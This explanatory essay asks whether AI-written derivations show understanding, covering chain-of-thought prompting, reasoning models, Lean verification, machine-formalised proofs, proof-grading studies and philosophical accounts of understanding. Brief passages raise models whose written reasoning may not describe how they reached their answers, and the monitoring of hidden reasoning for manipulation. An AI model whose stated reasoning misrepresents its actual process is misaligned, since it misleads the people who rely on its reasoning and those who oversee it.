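# Whether step-by-step derivations by AI systems show understanding or only derivability

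## Chains of thought, proofs and the three questions asked of them

A derivation is a sequence of steps that ends in a conclusion, and each step should follow from earlier ones. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write derivations ranging from school sums to proofs that settle open research problems. A reader can ask three separate questions about any of them. Are the steps valid, meaning that each one follows from earlier ones? Did the model reach its answer by following these steps? Is the ability to write them evidence that the model understands the subject?

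Validity concerns only the text. If every step holds, the conclusion can be derived from accepted premises, regardless of who or what found the derivation. The questions of process and understanding are about the model, and a correct text does not settle either.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer one, a few digits. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running it picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end. In symbols, the probability of an output y₁, …, yₙ after a prompt x is

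P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The probability of each token after the first depends on the model's own earlier output, so written steps can affect the answer. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the answer 1854, which the model produces as two tokens, "185" and "4". A model that answers directly produces them straight after the question, whereas one that first writes "1856 minus 2 equals" produces them with the subtraction already in its input. Each new token also adds a round of computation, so writing out steps gives the model more computation before it answers.

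Once a model has written a step, that step becomes part of its input. Researchers can stop a model halfway, alter a line of its working and restart it. The restarted model cannot distinguish the altered working from its own, as the computer scientist Alona Fyshe explains in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article for the Canadian AI institute Amii.

### From a prompting method to reasoning models

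A model's chain of thought is the text it generates before its answer, and the answer can depend on that text. The term took hold with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google. They put a few solved problems, with the working shown, before the question they wanted the model to answer. In one of these problems, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; the two cans make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

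Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Small models got worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues ran a control in which the working came after the answer, and the gain disappeared. So the working did more than remind the model of relevant arithmetic, since it helped only when it came first and the model could use it to produce the answer. These results are averages over many problems and do not show what happened in any single one. The team wrote that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

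The benefit was also mostly limited to the kinds of problems that people work out on paper. Sprague and colleagues pooled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that chains of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

In 2024 developers began training language models to produce the step-by-step reasoning that users had previously elicited with prompts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can do the scoring. Quanta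 Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that there is a definite answer to whether code runs or a proof is correct. On the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

Training that rewards right answers reinforces reasoning steps only to the extent that they help the model reach those answers. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages models to describe their reasoning accurately at all.

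### Four texts that people call "the reasoning"

The raw chain of thought is everything the model generates before its answer, including dead ends. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, it can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It is ordinary text, as the programmer Armin Ronacher stresses in *What Is Reasoning* (2026); special markers merely let the software separate it from the answer. A summary is a shorter text, usually written by a second model, that users may see in place of the raw chain. The write-up is the proof or explanation that the model delivers as its answer. A formal proof is a derivation written in a strict computer language so that a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step.

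The three questions are easy to confuse, and a famous result of May 2026 illustrates this. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. An internal reasoning model at OpenAI disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n. OpenAI (2026) published a proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians, and what it called an abridged version of the model's chain of thought.

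That last document was a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Yet OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. People edited the published proof too. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in a footnote to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then refined the exposition, again with Codex. The companion paper adds a simplified and generalised proof by its nine human authors, which derives the same theorem but is no longer the model's derivation. Bubeck dismissed the suggestion that Lean, a formal proof system, had played a part in the discovery, and outside mathematicians did the checking.

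A model's chain of thought can contain clues to its choices that the written proof leaves out. The model built its number systems around the prime 3, although the prime 2 would have made the notation simpler. Alon and colleagues call the reason unclear. The only clue they offer is a line in the chain of thought about possible "nuisances" that arise with 2 and disappear with 3. The proof is valid without that line, but a reader cannot learn from the proof alone why the model chose 3.

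### What outsiders get to see

The leading companies mostly do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI set the pattern with o1, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor the chain for signs of, for example, manipulation. Monitoring works only if the company does not train the chain to look presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show users an unpolished chain. By September 2026, OpenAI was emphasizing competition. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract "protected reasoning" from its models, which could help others reproduce the models' abilities.

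OpenAI still does not expose the raw reasoning of its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, though developers can request a summary. Google likewise offers "thought summaries". According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain, a different model writes the summary, and the newest models omit the summary unless a developer asks for it. The hidden text still takes up room in the model's input, and customers pay for it.

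Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception, so outside researchers do much of their work on them. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such model, although OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to show users a summary because the raw text may contain harmful material. The scientists Quanta Magazine interviewed, including critics of AI reasoning, all accepted that poor results from open models may not apply to the best commercial ones.

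Everyone else often has to judge how a leading model reasons from a rewritten version of its reasoning. A summary may drop a wrong turn or hide a gap, and readers can't tell. After the Erdős result, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of computing at Leiden University, objected that companies keep secret the basic information needed to assess such announcements, from the prompts to the computing power (*Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Smithsonian magazine).

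### Seventeen times twenty-four

A small case makes the three questions easier to hold apart. Someone asks a model for 17 × 24, and it writes:

17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408.

The steps are valid. Twenty-four is 20 + 4, 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the two products add up to 408. The line doesn't show the splitting of 24, but both equalities are true and a reader can fill the gap. Checking this requires no knowledge of the model, and the result would be the same if a child had written the line or random typing had produced it.

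The model could have got 408 that way, by adding 340 and 68, since both numbers were in its input when it produced 408. It could also have memorised the answer. A product this small very probably occurs in its training data, and the model might have written "340 + 68" first merely because such working usually precedes an answer. Or it could have used a different method, doubling 17 and halving 24 to get 34 × 12, which is 34 × 10 plus 34 × 2, again 340 + 68.

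One could test this by changing 68 to 78 and restarting the model just before its answer. An answer of 418 would suggest that the model uses the written numbers. An answer of 408 would suggest either that it doesn't or that it noticed the error and corrected it.

Another question is whether the model understands why the method works. It works because 17 rows of 24 dots can be split into 17 rows of 20 and 17 rows of 4 without changing the total. (In general, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c.) Someone who sees this can also work out 17 × 19 as 340 − 17 and explain what is wrong with 17 × 24 = 340 + 4. Someone who has only learned the steps may be unable to do either. It is disputed whether such abilities constitute understanding or are only signs of it, but the single line above demonstrates none of them.

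Any of the three answers can change without changing the others. The model that recalls 408 and then writes out the sum has written valid steps that did not produce its answer. Another model might write 17 × 24 = 350 + 58 = 408, where both products are wrong but the errors cancel. If the model did add 350 and 58, its steps produced the answer but are invalid. This kind of luck occurs in practice. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence.

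A pupil who does long multiplication by rote writes valid steps and gets the answer from them, but may have no idea why the method works. Someone who does understand the method could still slip on 17 × 4 and write 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, the same team judged 46% to be almost correct, with only a minor fault such as a calculation error or one missing step. So a right or wrong result is only weak evidence about understanding.

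### When nobody can check the answer

These questions matter very little for 17 × 24, because a calculator can check the answer. They also matter little for a proof that experts or a proof assistant can verify, because the theorem holds however the model found the proof. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related comparison with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows what associations AlphaFold relies on, but they seem to work. Bubeck prefers to talk about what models can do, and that seems to be enough for results that people can verify.

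But people cannot check most of a model's answers with a calculator. Suppose a model recommends a treatment for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses and gives its reasons. The doctor cannot check the recommendation except by trying it, so any trust in it has to rest on those reasons. Valid steps are not enough, because they can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. If the steps did not produce the recommendation, checking them for mistakes may miss its real basis, which could be some detail of the question that the text never mentions. And if the model follows a recipe without understanding why it works, its record with ordinary patients is a poor guide to how it will do with this one. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason" because trust depends on it. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, asks for something that sounds more modest,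 a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. The doctor would need at least that reliability, and cannot confirm it from a single well-written explanation.

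## What a valid derivation establishes and how validity is checked

The strictest definition of a derivation is about a hundred years old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) attributes it to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom, one of a fixed set of starting statements, or follow from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ ("if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ"). A statement is provable, or derivable, if some such list ends with it, whether or not anyone has written the list down.

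The definition also covers everyday reasoning if we allow premises alongside the axioms. Take the premises "12 is divisible by 4" and "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even". The next line can be "12 is even", because the two premises have the forms Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Checking this step doesn't require knowing what "even" means. If we replaced "even" with a nonsense word throughout, the last line would still follow.

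So a valid derivation establishes only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. If we replace the second premise with "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is odd", the derivation of "12 is odd" is just as valid as the first one.

Mathematicians don't write their proofs as lists of this kind. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, calls the idea that they do "a convenient lie" and knows of nobody who ever submitted an article in Hilbert's system. Published proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Writing out all of those steps used to be very slow. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

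### How Lean checks a step

Lean, the proof assistant that most mathematicians use, treats a proof as an object that carries a label, and the label is the statement it proves. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Hilbert's rule then takes one line:

```
theorem step (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

The brackets introduce two statements, P and Q, a proof h of "if P, then Q", and a proof p of P. The Q after the brackets is the goal. The proof is `h p`, the function h applied to p. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that h takes a proof of P and that p is one. If p were a proof of some other statement, Lean would report an error.

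Other steps are calculations. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes a one-word proof of 1 + 1 = 2, `rfl`, which is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Lean defines 1 as the successor of 0 and 2 as the successor of 1. Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + (successor of m) = successor of (n + m). By these definitions, 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0, which is the successor of 1, which is 2. Both sides are now the same expression, so reflexivity applies.

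*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 = 2 whose entire proof is the word `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished work that closes any goal, true or false. Users can find it by having Lean list the axioms on which a theorem depends, since a `sorry` in the proof, or in any result it relies on, appears as an extra axiom. A clean list contains at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

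### What a pass certifies

When a theorem passes, this shows only that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

How strictly a proof should be checked depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The strictest check for these proofs is a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox so that rogue code can't do damage, exports it, rechecks it with the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.

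Even then, one must trust Lean's logic, its kernel, and the tool and its sandbox. Support for the logic comes from a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, cited by Hales, which shows that standard set theory and a version of the type theory behind Lean can each be encoded in the other, if some further axioms are added to the set theory. The kernel is ordinary software and has had bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it was wrong. In an account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean developers trace the error to a fault in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which anything follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. Checking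 proofs with several independently written kernels reduces this risk, because a bad proof would have to exploit a fault in every one of them.

Finally, the reader has to trust whoever wrote the formal statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes out what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as a statement.

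That slip would be noticed, since nobody could prove the result. A slip that makes the theorem trivially true is worse, because it can go unnoticed. If the author had restricted a, b and c to natural numbers below 0, the theorem would hold because no such numbers exist, and the check would pass. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, argues that recognising whether a formal statement means what people intended takes human judgement, and that no certificate can contain that judgement.

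The amount of judgement this takes varies enormously. Buzzard's Fermat example is two lines long, and an expert spots the error immediately. By contrast, the company Axiom has a machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is less circular than it sounds, because a wrong definition would probably drop a genuine group from the list, and the classification would then be false and have no proof.

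Readers sometimes miss even an obvious mismatch between formal code and the theorem in the paper it accompanies. In OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical manuscripts, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### Fermat in thirteen million lines

Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap. Wiles spent a year closing it, eventually working with his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long.

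In August 2026 a team of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics it builds on. The agents proved the roughly 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean or mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes told the agents what to do first.

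The mathematics was already known. The argument builds a curve from a supposed solution, then shows that this curve would have to correspond to a specific kind of modular form (a highly symmetric function) and that no form of that kind exists. The agents added every step that Wiles and later authors had left to the reader.

Nobody needs to review the 29,500 intermediate statements before trusting the result. If an agent had labelled a statement "Mazur's theorem" but stated a weaker claim, Lean would have rejected any later step for which the weaker claim was not enough. If it was enough for every later step, the proof would stand. The agents did usually check one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones, which saved them from attempting impossible proofs. Readers who want to know what was proved need to understand only the final statement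 and the definitions it uses. Comparator confirmed that this statement matches the one in Mathlib. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms, and nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it.

Anyone can check the proof if they have a computer with enough memory to compile it. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried, and he declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

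### A proof that nobody had read

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all of the function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. This implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was new mathematics, and he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean without a paper to explain them.

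Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the work of formalizing it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

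Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, and that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend and found no errors.

The 17 million lines were a poor measure of how much argument the theorem needs. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. That version also passed Rubinstein's checks, with six kernels. Alpöge had said there was no paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that the figure was a joke; the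 real figure was about 60,000, and he expected most of those pages to prove unnecessary.

Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that at the end of November no human had read the original code. Rubinstein had begun a guide for readers, which was 265 pages long in its second draft. It reduces the argument's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yet there was no longer any serious doubt that it is true, which makes this close to the extreme case of a correct proof that nobody understands.

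A kernel can't check a proof written in ordinary English, so a person or an AI model has to read it. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in prose by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models were reporting problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### Sixteen sixty-fourths

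The cheapest way to grade a derivation in prose is to look only at the answer. Here is a pupil simplifying a fraction by striking out the digit 6 from the top and the bottom:

16/64 = 1/4.

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid. Cancelling works on common factors, as in (6 × 1)/(6 × 4) = 1/4. The sixes in 16/64 are digits, and the fraction is (10 + 6)/(60 + 4). Cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38.

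If a fraction has 10a + b on top and 10b + c on the bottom, striking out b gives the correct result exactly when (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c, which simplifies to 10ab = 9ac + bc. For 16/64, where a = 1, b = 6 and c = 4, both sides are 60. The only other fractions below 1 that work are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Someone who can't simplify fractions could get full marks on a test made up of these four by striking out the shared digit.

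A bad method usually produces some wrong answers on a long exam. Still, the score measures how often the final answers are right, so any conclusion about the steps is an inference. A question that asks for a proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key.

### Experts with a mark scheme

Human graders read the whole argument and award points against a rubric. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, reports the best-known early results for reasoning models. Experts graded the models' attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems. Nearly all of the models earned less than 5% of the points, although models of the same generation did well in contests that ask only for a number.

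Those grades, which people still cite, describe models from early 2025. By mid-2026, leading models did well enough on the same olympiad that researchers needed harder problems to tell them apart. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 245 such problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. The best model tested, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

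The most common cause of GPT-5.5's failures was a mistaken strategy or a misreading of the problem, which accounted for 41 of 94 cases. Faulty reasoning accounted for 26. Since 2025, the weakness had partly shifted from flawed arguments to wrong initial approaches.

Expert marking doesn't scale, though, because a model can write proofs faster than any department can read them, and training a model on proofs requires a grade for every attempt.

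### Scoring one step at a time

A process reward model is a language model trained to grade each step of a solution. People label the steps of many sample solutions as right or wrong, and the model learns to predict the labels. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the predicted probabilities that its steps are right. A solution with 20 steps at 98% each scores 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so a long solution needs a very high probability at every step to score well. Such a model ought to mark down the step that cancels the sixes, even though the answer, 1/4, is correct.

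Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the standard case for the method in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 step labels, trained a grader on them, and used it to choose among many attempts at each competition problem. Its choice had the right final answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. But success was still measured by the final answer, which is only weak evidence of how often the grader was right about a step.

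Many step-labelling schemes stop at the first mistake. Kong and colleagues object that models' proofs often contain a small slip, such as bad notation, well before the flaw that invalidates the argument. Their experts read each proof to the end and separated recoverable errors, which a minor correction would fix, from fatal ones.

### Models as judges

The quickest substitute for an expert is to ask a general-purpose model whether the proof is valid. Kong and colleagues tested this on 888 model-written proofs that experts had already labelled. Many were hard cases because the team deliberately kept proofs on which repeated machine verdicts disagreed.

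| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

A judge that accepted every proof would have perfect accuracy on the valid ones, so Kong and colleagues combine accuracy on valid proofs (a) and accuracy on invalid proofs (b) into a balanced score. The score is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is zero if either accuracy is zero. When only the verdict counts, GPT-5.5 scores 76.0 and Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted most of the invalid proofs, scores 54.4. When the judge's reasons must also agree with the experts', DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest score, 65.1.

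The last column shows that the 16/64 problem also affects the models judging the proofs. Their accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points when they also had to give the right reasons for rejecting a proof. The drop comes from cases where the judge correctly rejected the proof but misidentified what was wrong with it or missed part of it. A developer who checks only the judges' verdicts will therefore overrate them.

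Strict judges also make mistakes by rejecting valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too severe, for instance by treating a conventional omission as a gap. On 31 doctoral-level problems that allowed a direct comparison, models that were better at writing proofs were clearly better at rejecting bad ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but their overall balanced score as judges was barely related to their proving ability (0.21).

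Training a specialised judge helps. The team trained a fairly weak open model on about 2,000 expert annotations and on repaired proofs, rewarding it for both correct verdicts and sound reasons. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run did. On 94 held-out labelled proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, for a balanced score of 82.1. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs.

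A single run caught 77% of the invalid proofs, and using eight runs changed both that rate and the share of valid proofs rejected by only a few points. If the runs erred independently, eight of them would have missed almost no invalid proofs and rejected most of the valid ones. The runs mostly made the same mistakes, so asking the same judge again adds little as a second opinion.

This trained judge also produced the 64.5% and 48.9% above, so those figures include its errors. If its error rates there were the same as on the 94 test proofs, a model whose undergraduate proofs were actually 77% valid would score about 64.5%. This correction is rough because the test proofs came from a pool chosen for being hard to judge.

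### Translating prose into Lean

To avoid relying on unreliable judges, a model can translate the prose proof into Lean, whose kernel then checks the formal version. Hales calls such autoformalisation "a practical reality" as of 2026, and Anthropic expects formal proofs to commonly accompany the versions written for people.

Formal checking is far better than any of the graders above at verifying the theorem itself, provided the formal statement is right, but it is less useful for judging the prose proof. The translator has to supply every step the author skipped, and may get around an author's mistake by reaching the same conclusion another way. The kernel then certifies the repaired argument, even though the original is still wrong. For example, Lean can confirm that 16/64 = 1/4 with a one-line calculation, but that calculation doesn't test whether cancelling the sixes is a valid step.

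## What it takes to understand a proof

A person can check every step of a proof, as Lean does, find nothing wrong, and still be puzzled by it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described this in *Science and Method* (1908). He wrote that some people say they understand a proof once they have checked each inference, but most also want to know why the inferences "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Until they see that, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

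A group of mostly French mathematicians, writing under the shared pen name Nicolas Bourbaki, argued in 1950 that someone has not really understood a proof if they have checked every deduction but have not tried to see which ideas led to this chain of deductions instead of another.

Neither Poincaré nor Bourbaki spelled out what understanding a proof requires beyond checking its steps. Philosophers have since given two detailed answers. One is that understanding consists in having certain abilities, and the other is that it consists in working out the plan behind the proof.

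### Sums of two squares, proved twice

The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also one, as 7² + 4² or 8² + 1². The ancient mathematician Diophantus noticed this, and it holds in general. If x and y are each the sum of two whole-number squares, then so is xy. Avigad (2026) gives two proofs in *Mathematical Understanding*.

The first needs only school algebra. Let x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², and multiply out:

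xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Every line of the derivation is correct, and for 5 and 13 it gives 4² + 7² = 65. But the second line subtracts 2abcd and then adds it back, and the only visible reason is that this works.

The second proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi. Multiplying a number by its conjugate gives its norm, written N:

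N(a + bi) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − b²i² = a² + b².

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Both i and −i are square roots of −1, and the rules of addition and multiplication are the same for both, so a correct calculation stays correct if we replace i by −i throughout. The conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates, which gives N(α)N(β) = N(αβ) for any Gaussian integers α and β. The theorem now follows in one line. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

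A proof assistant would accept either argument. Avigad reports that the second typically gives people an "aha moment" when they first see it, and that even experts still enjoy it. It also shows where the two mysterious squares in the first proof come from. Since (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, they are the squares of the product's real and imaginary parts. The second proof also accounts for the other way of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Since 3 − 2i has the same norm as 3 + 2i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, we get 65 = 8² + 1².

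Mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts, which suggests that a proof is more than a way of establishing that a theorem is true.

### A bundle of abilities

Avigad argues that to say people understand a concept or a proof is to credit them with a set of abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means that a student understands complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply, and Avigad builds his account on answers of this kind. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each inference and to discover the proof and others like it.

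In 2008 he listed eleven abilities that we may mean when we say someone understands a proof. The proof using Gaussian integers illustrates several of them. Someone who understands it can outline it by saying that sums of two squares are norms and that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. They can distinguish the key step, moving to a larger number system, from the routine algebra. They can also motivate that step by pointing out that a² + b² has no useful factors without i, but with i it factors as (a + bi)(a − bi).

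They can also say what happens if the theorem changes. It is false for three squares instead of two, because 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0, but their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares. They can find similar proofs too. Replacing i with a square root of −2 shows that if two numbers have the form a² + 2b², so does their product. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

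The list ends with "and so on", which Avigad doesn't regard as a defect, since everyday talk of understanding is just as open-ended and varies with context. For example, we expect less of a student who understands groups than of a specialist. He also holds that a theory of mathematical understanding can set aside how the abilities are implemented, whether in human brains, computer algorithms, neural networks or whole communities. So his account doesn't rule out a machine that understands, but writing one correct proof would demonstrate only a few of the abilities.

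### The plan of a proof, drawn as a tree

In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris define understanding a proof as having been able to "rationally reconstruct" the plan underlying it.

They take the idea of a plan from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action. A person who intends to build a house divides that intention into narrower ones, such as digging the foundations and connecting the water, and then divides those in turn. A proof starts with the intention to prove the theorem. The author breaks it into smaller intentions until each one is a single inference that he or she can carry out directly. The result is a tree with the theorem at its root and, below each intention, the steps the author chose to fulfil it.

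Their example is the claim that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. The written proof takes two cases. If n is even, then n = 2k for some integer k, and n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k) = 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, and n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both results are even, which proves the claim. This is the plan:

```
Show: n² + 3n is even for every integer n
├─ Show: it is even if n is even
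│  ├─ Infer: n = 2k for some integer k
│  └─ Show: it is even if n = 2k
│     ├─ Infer: n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k)
│     └─ Show: this number is even
│        ├─ Infer: it equals 2(2k² + 3k)
│        └─ Infer: it is even
├─ Show: it is even if n is odd
│  ├─ Infer: n = 2k + 1 for some integer k
│  └─ Show: it is even if n = 2k + 1
│     ├─ Infer: n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1)
│     └─ Show: this number is even
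│        ├─ Infer: it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2)
│        └─ Infer: it is even
└─ Infer: n² + 3n is even for every integer n
```

The nine "Infer" lines, read from top to bottom, are the proof. Checking it requires only those lines, but understanding it also requires recovering the seven "Show" lines, most of which the author never wrote down. Hamami and Morris call this the tracking part.

The other part is rationality, which means the reader must be able to make each of the author's decisions for themselves. The author splits the integers into even and odd because that is a standard way to prove something about all integers, especially when the claim is about evenness. The author rearranges the expression as 2 times something because that is what "even" means. A reader who follows both cases but can't think why anyone would split the integers this way has recovered the proof's tree but not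 the reason for its first branch.

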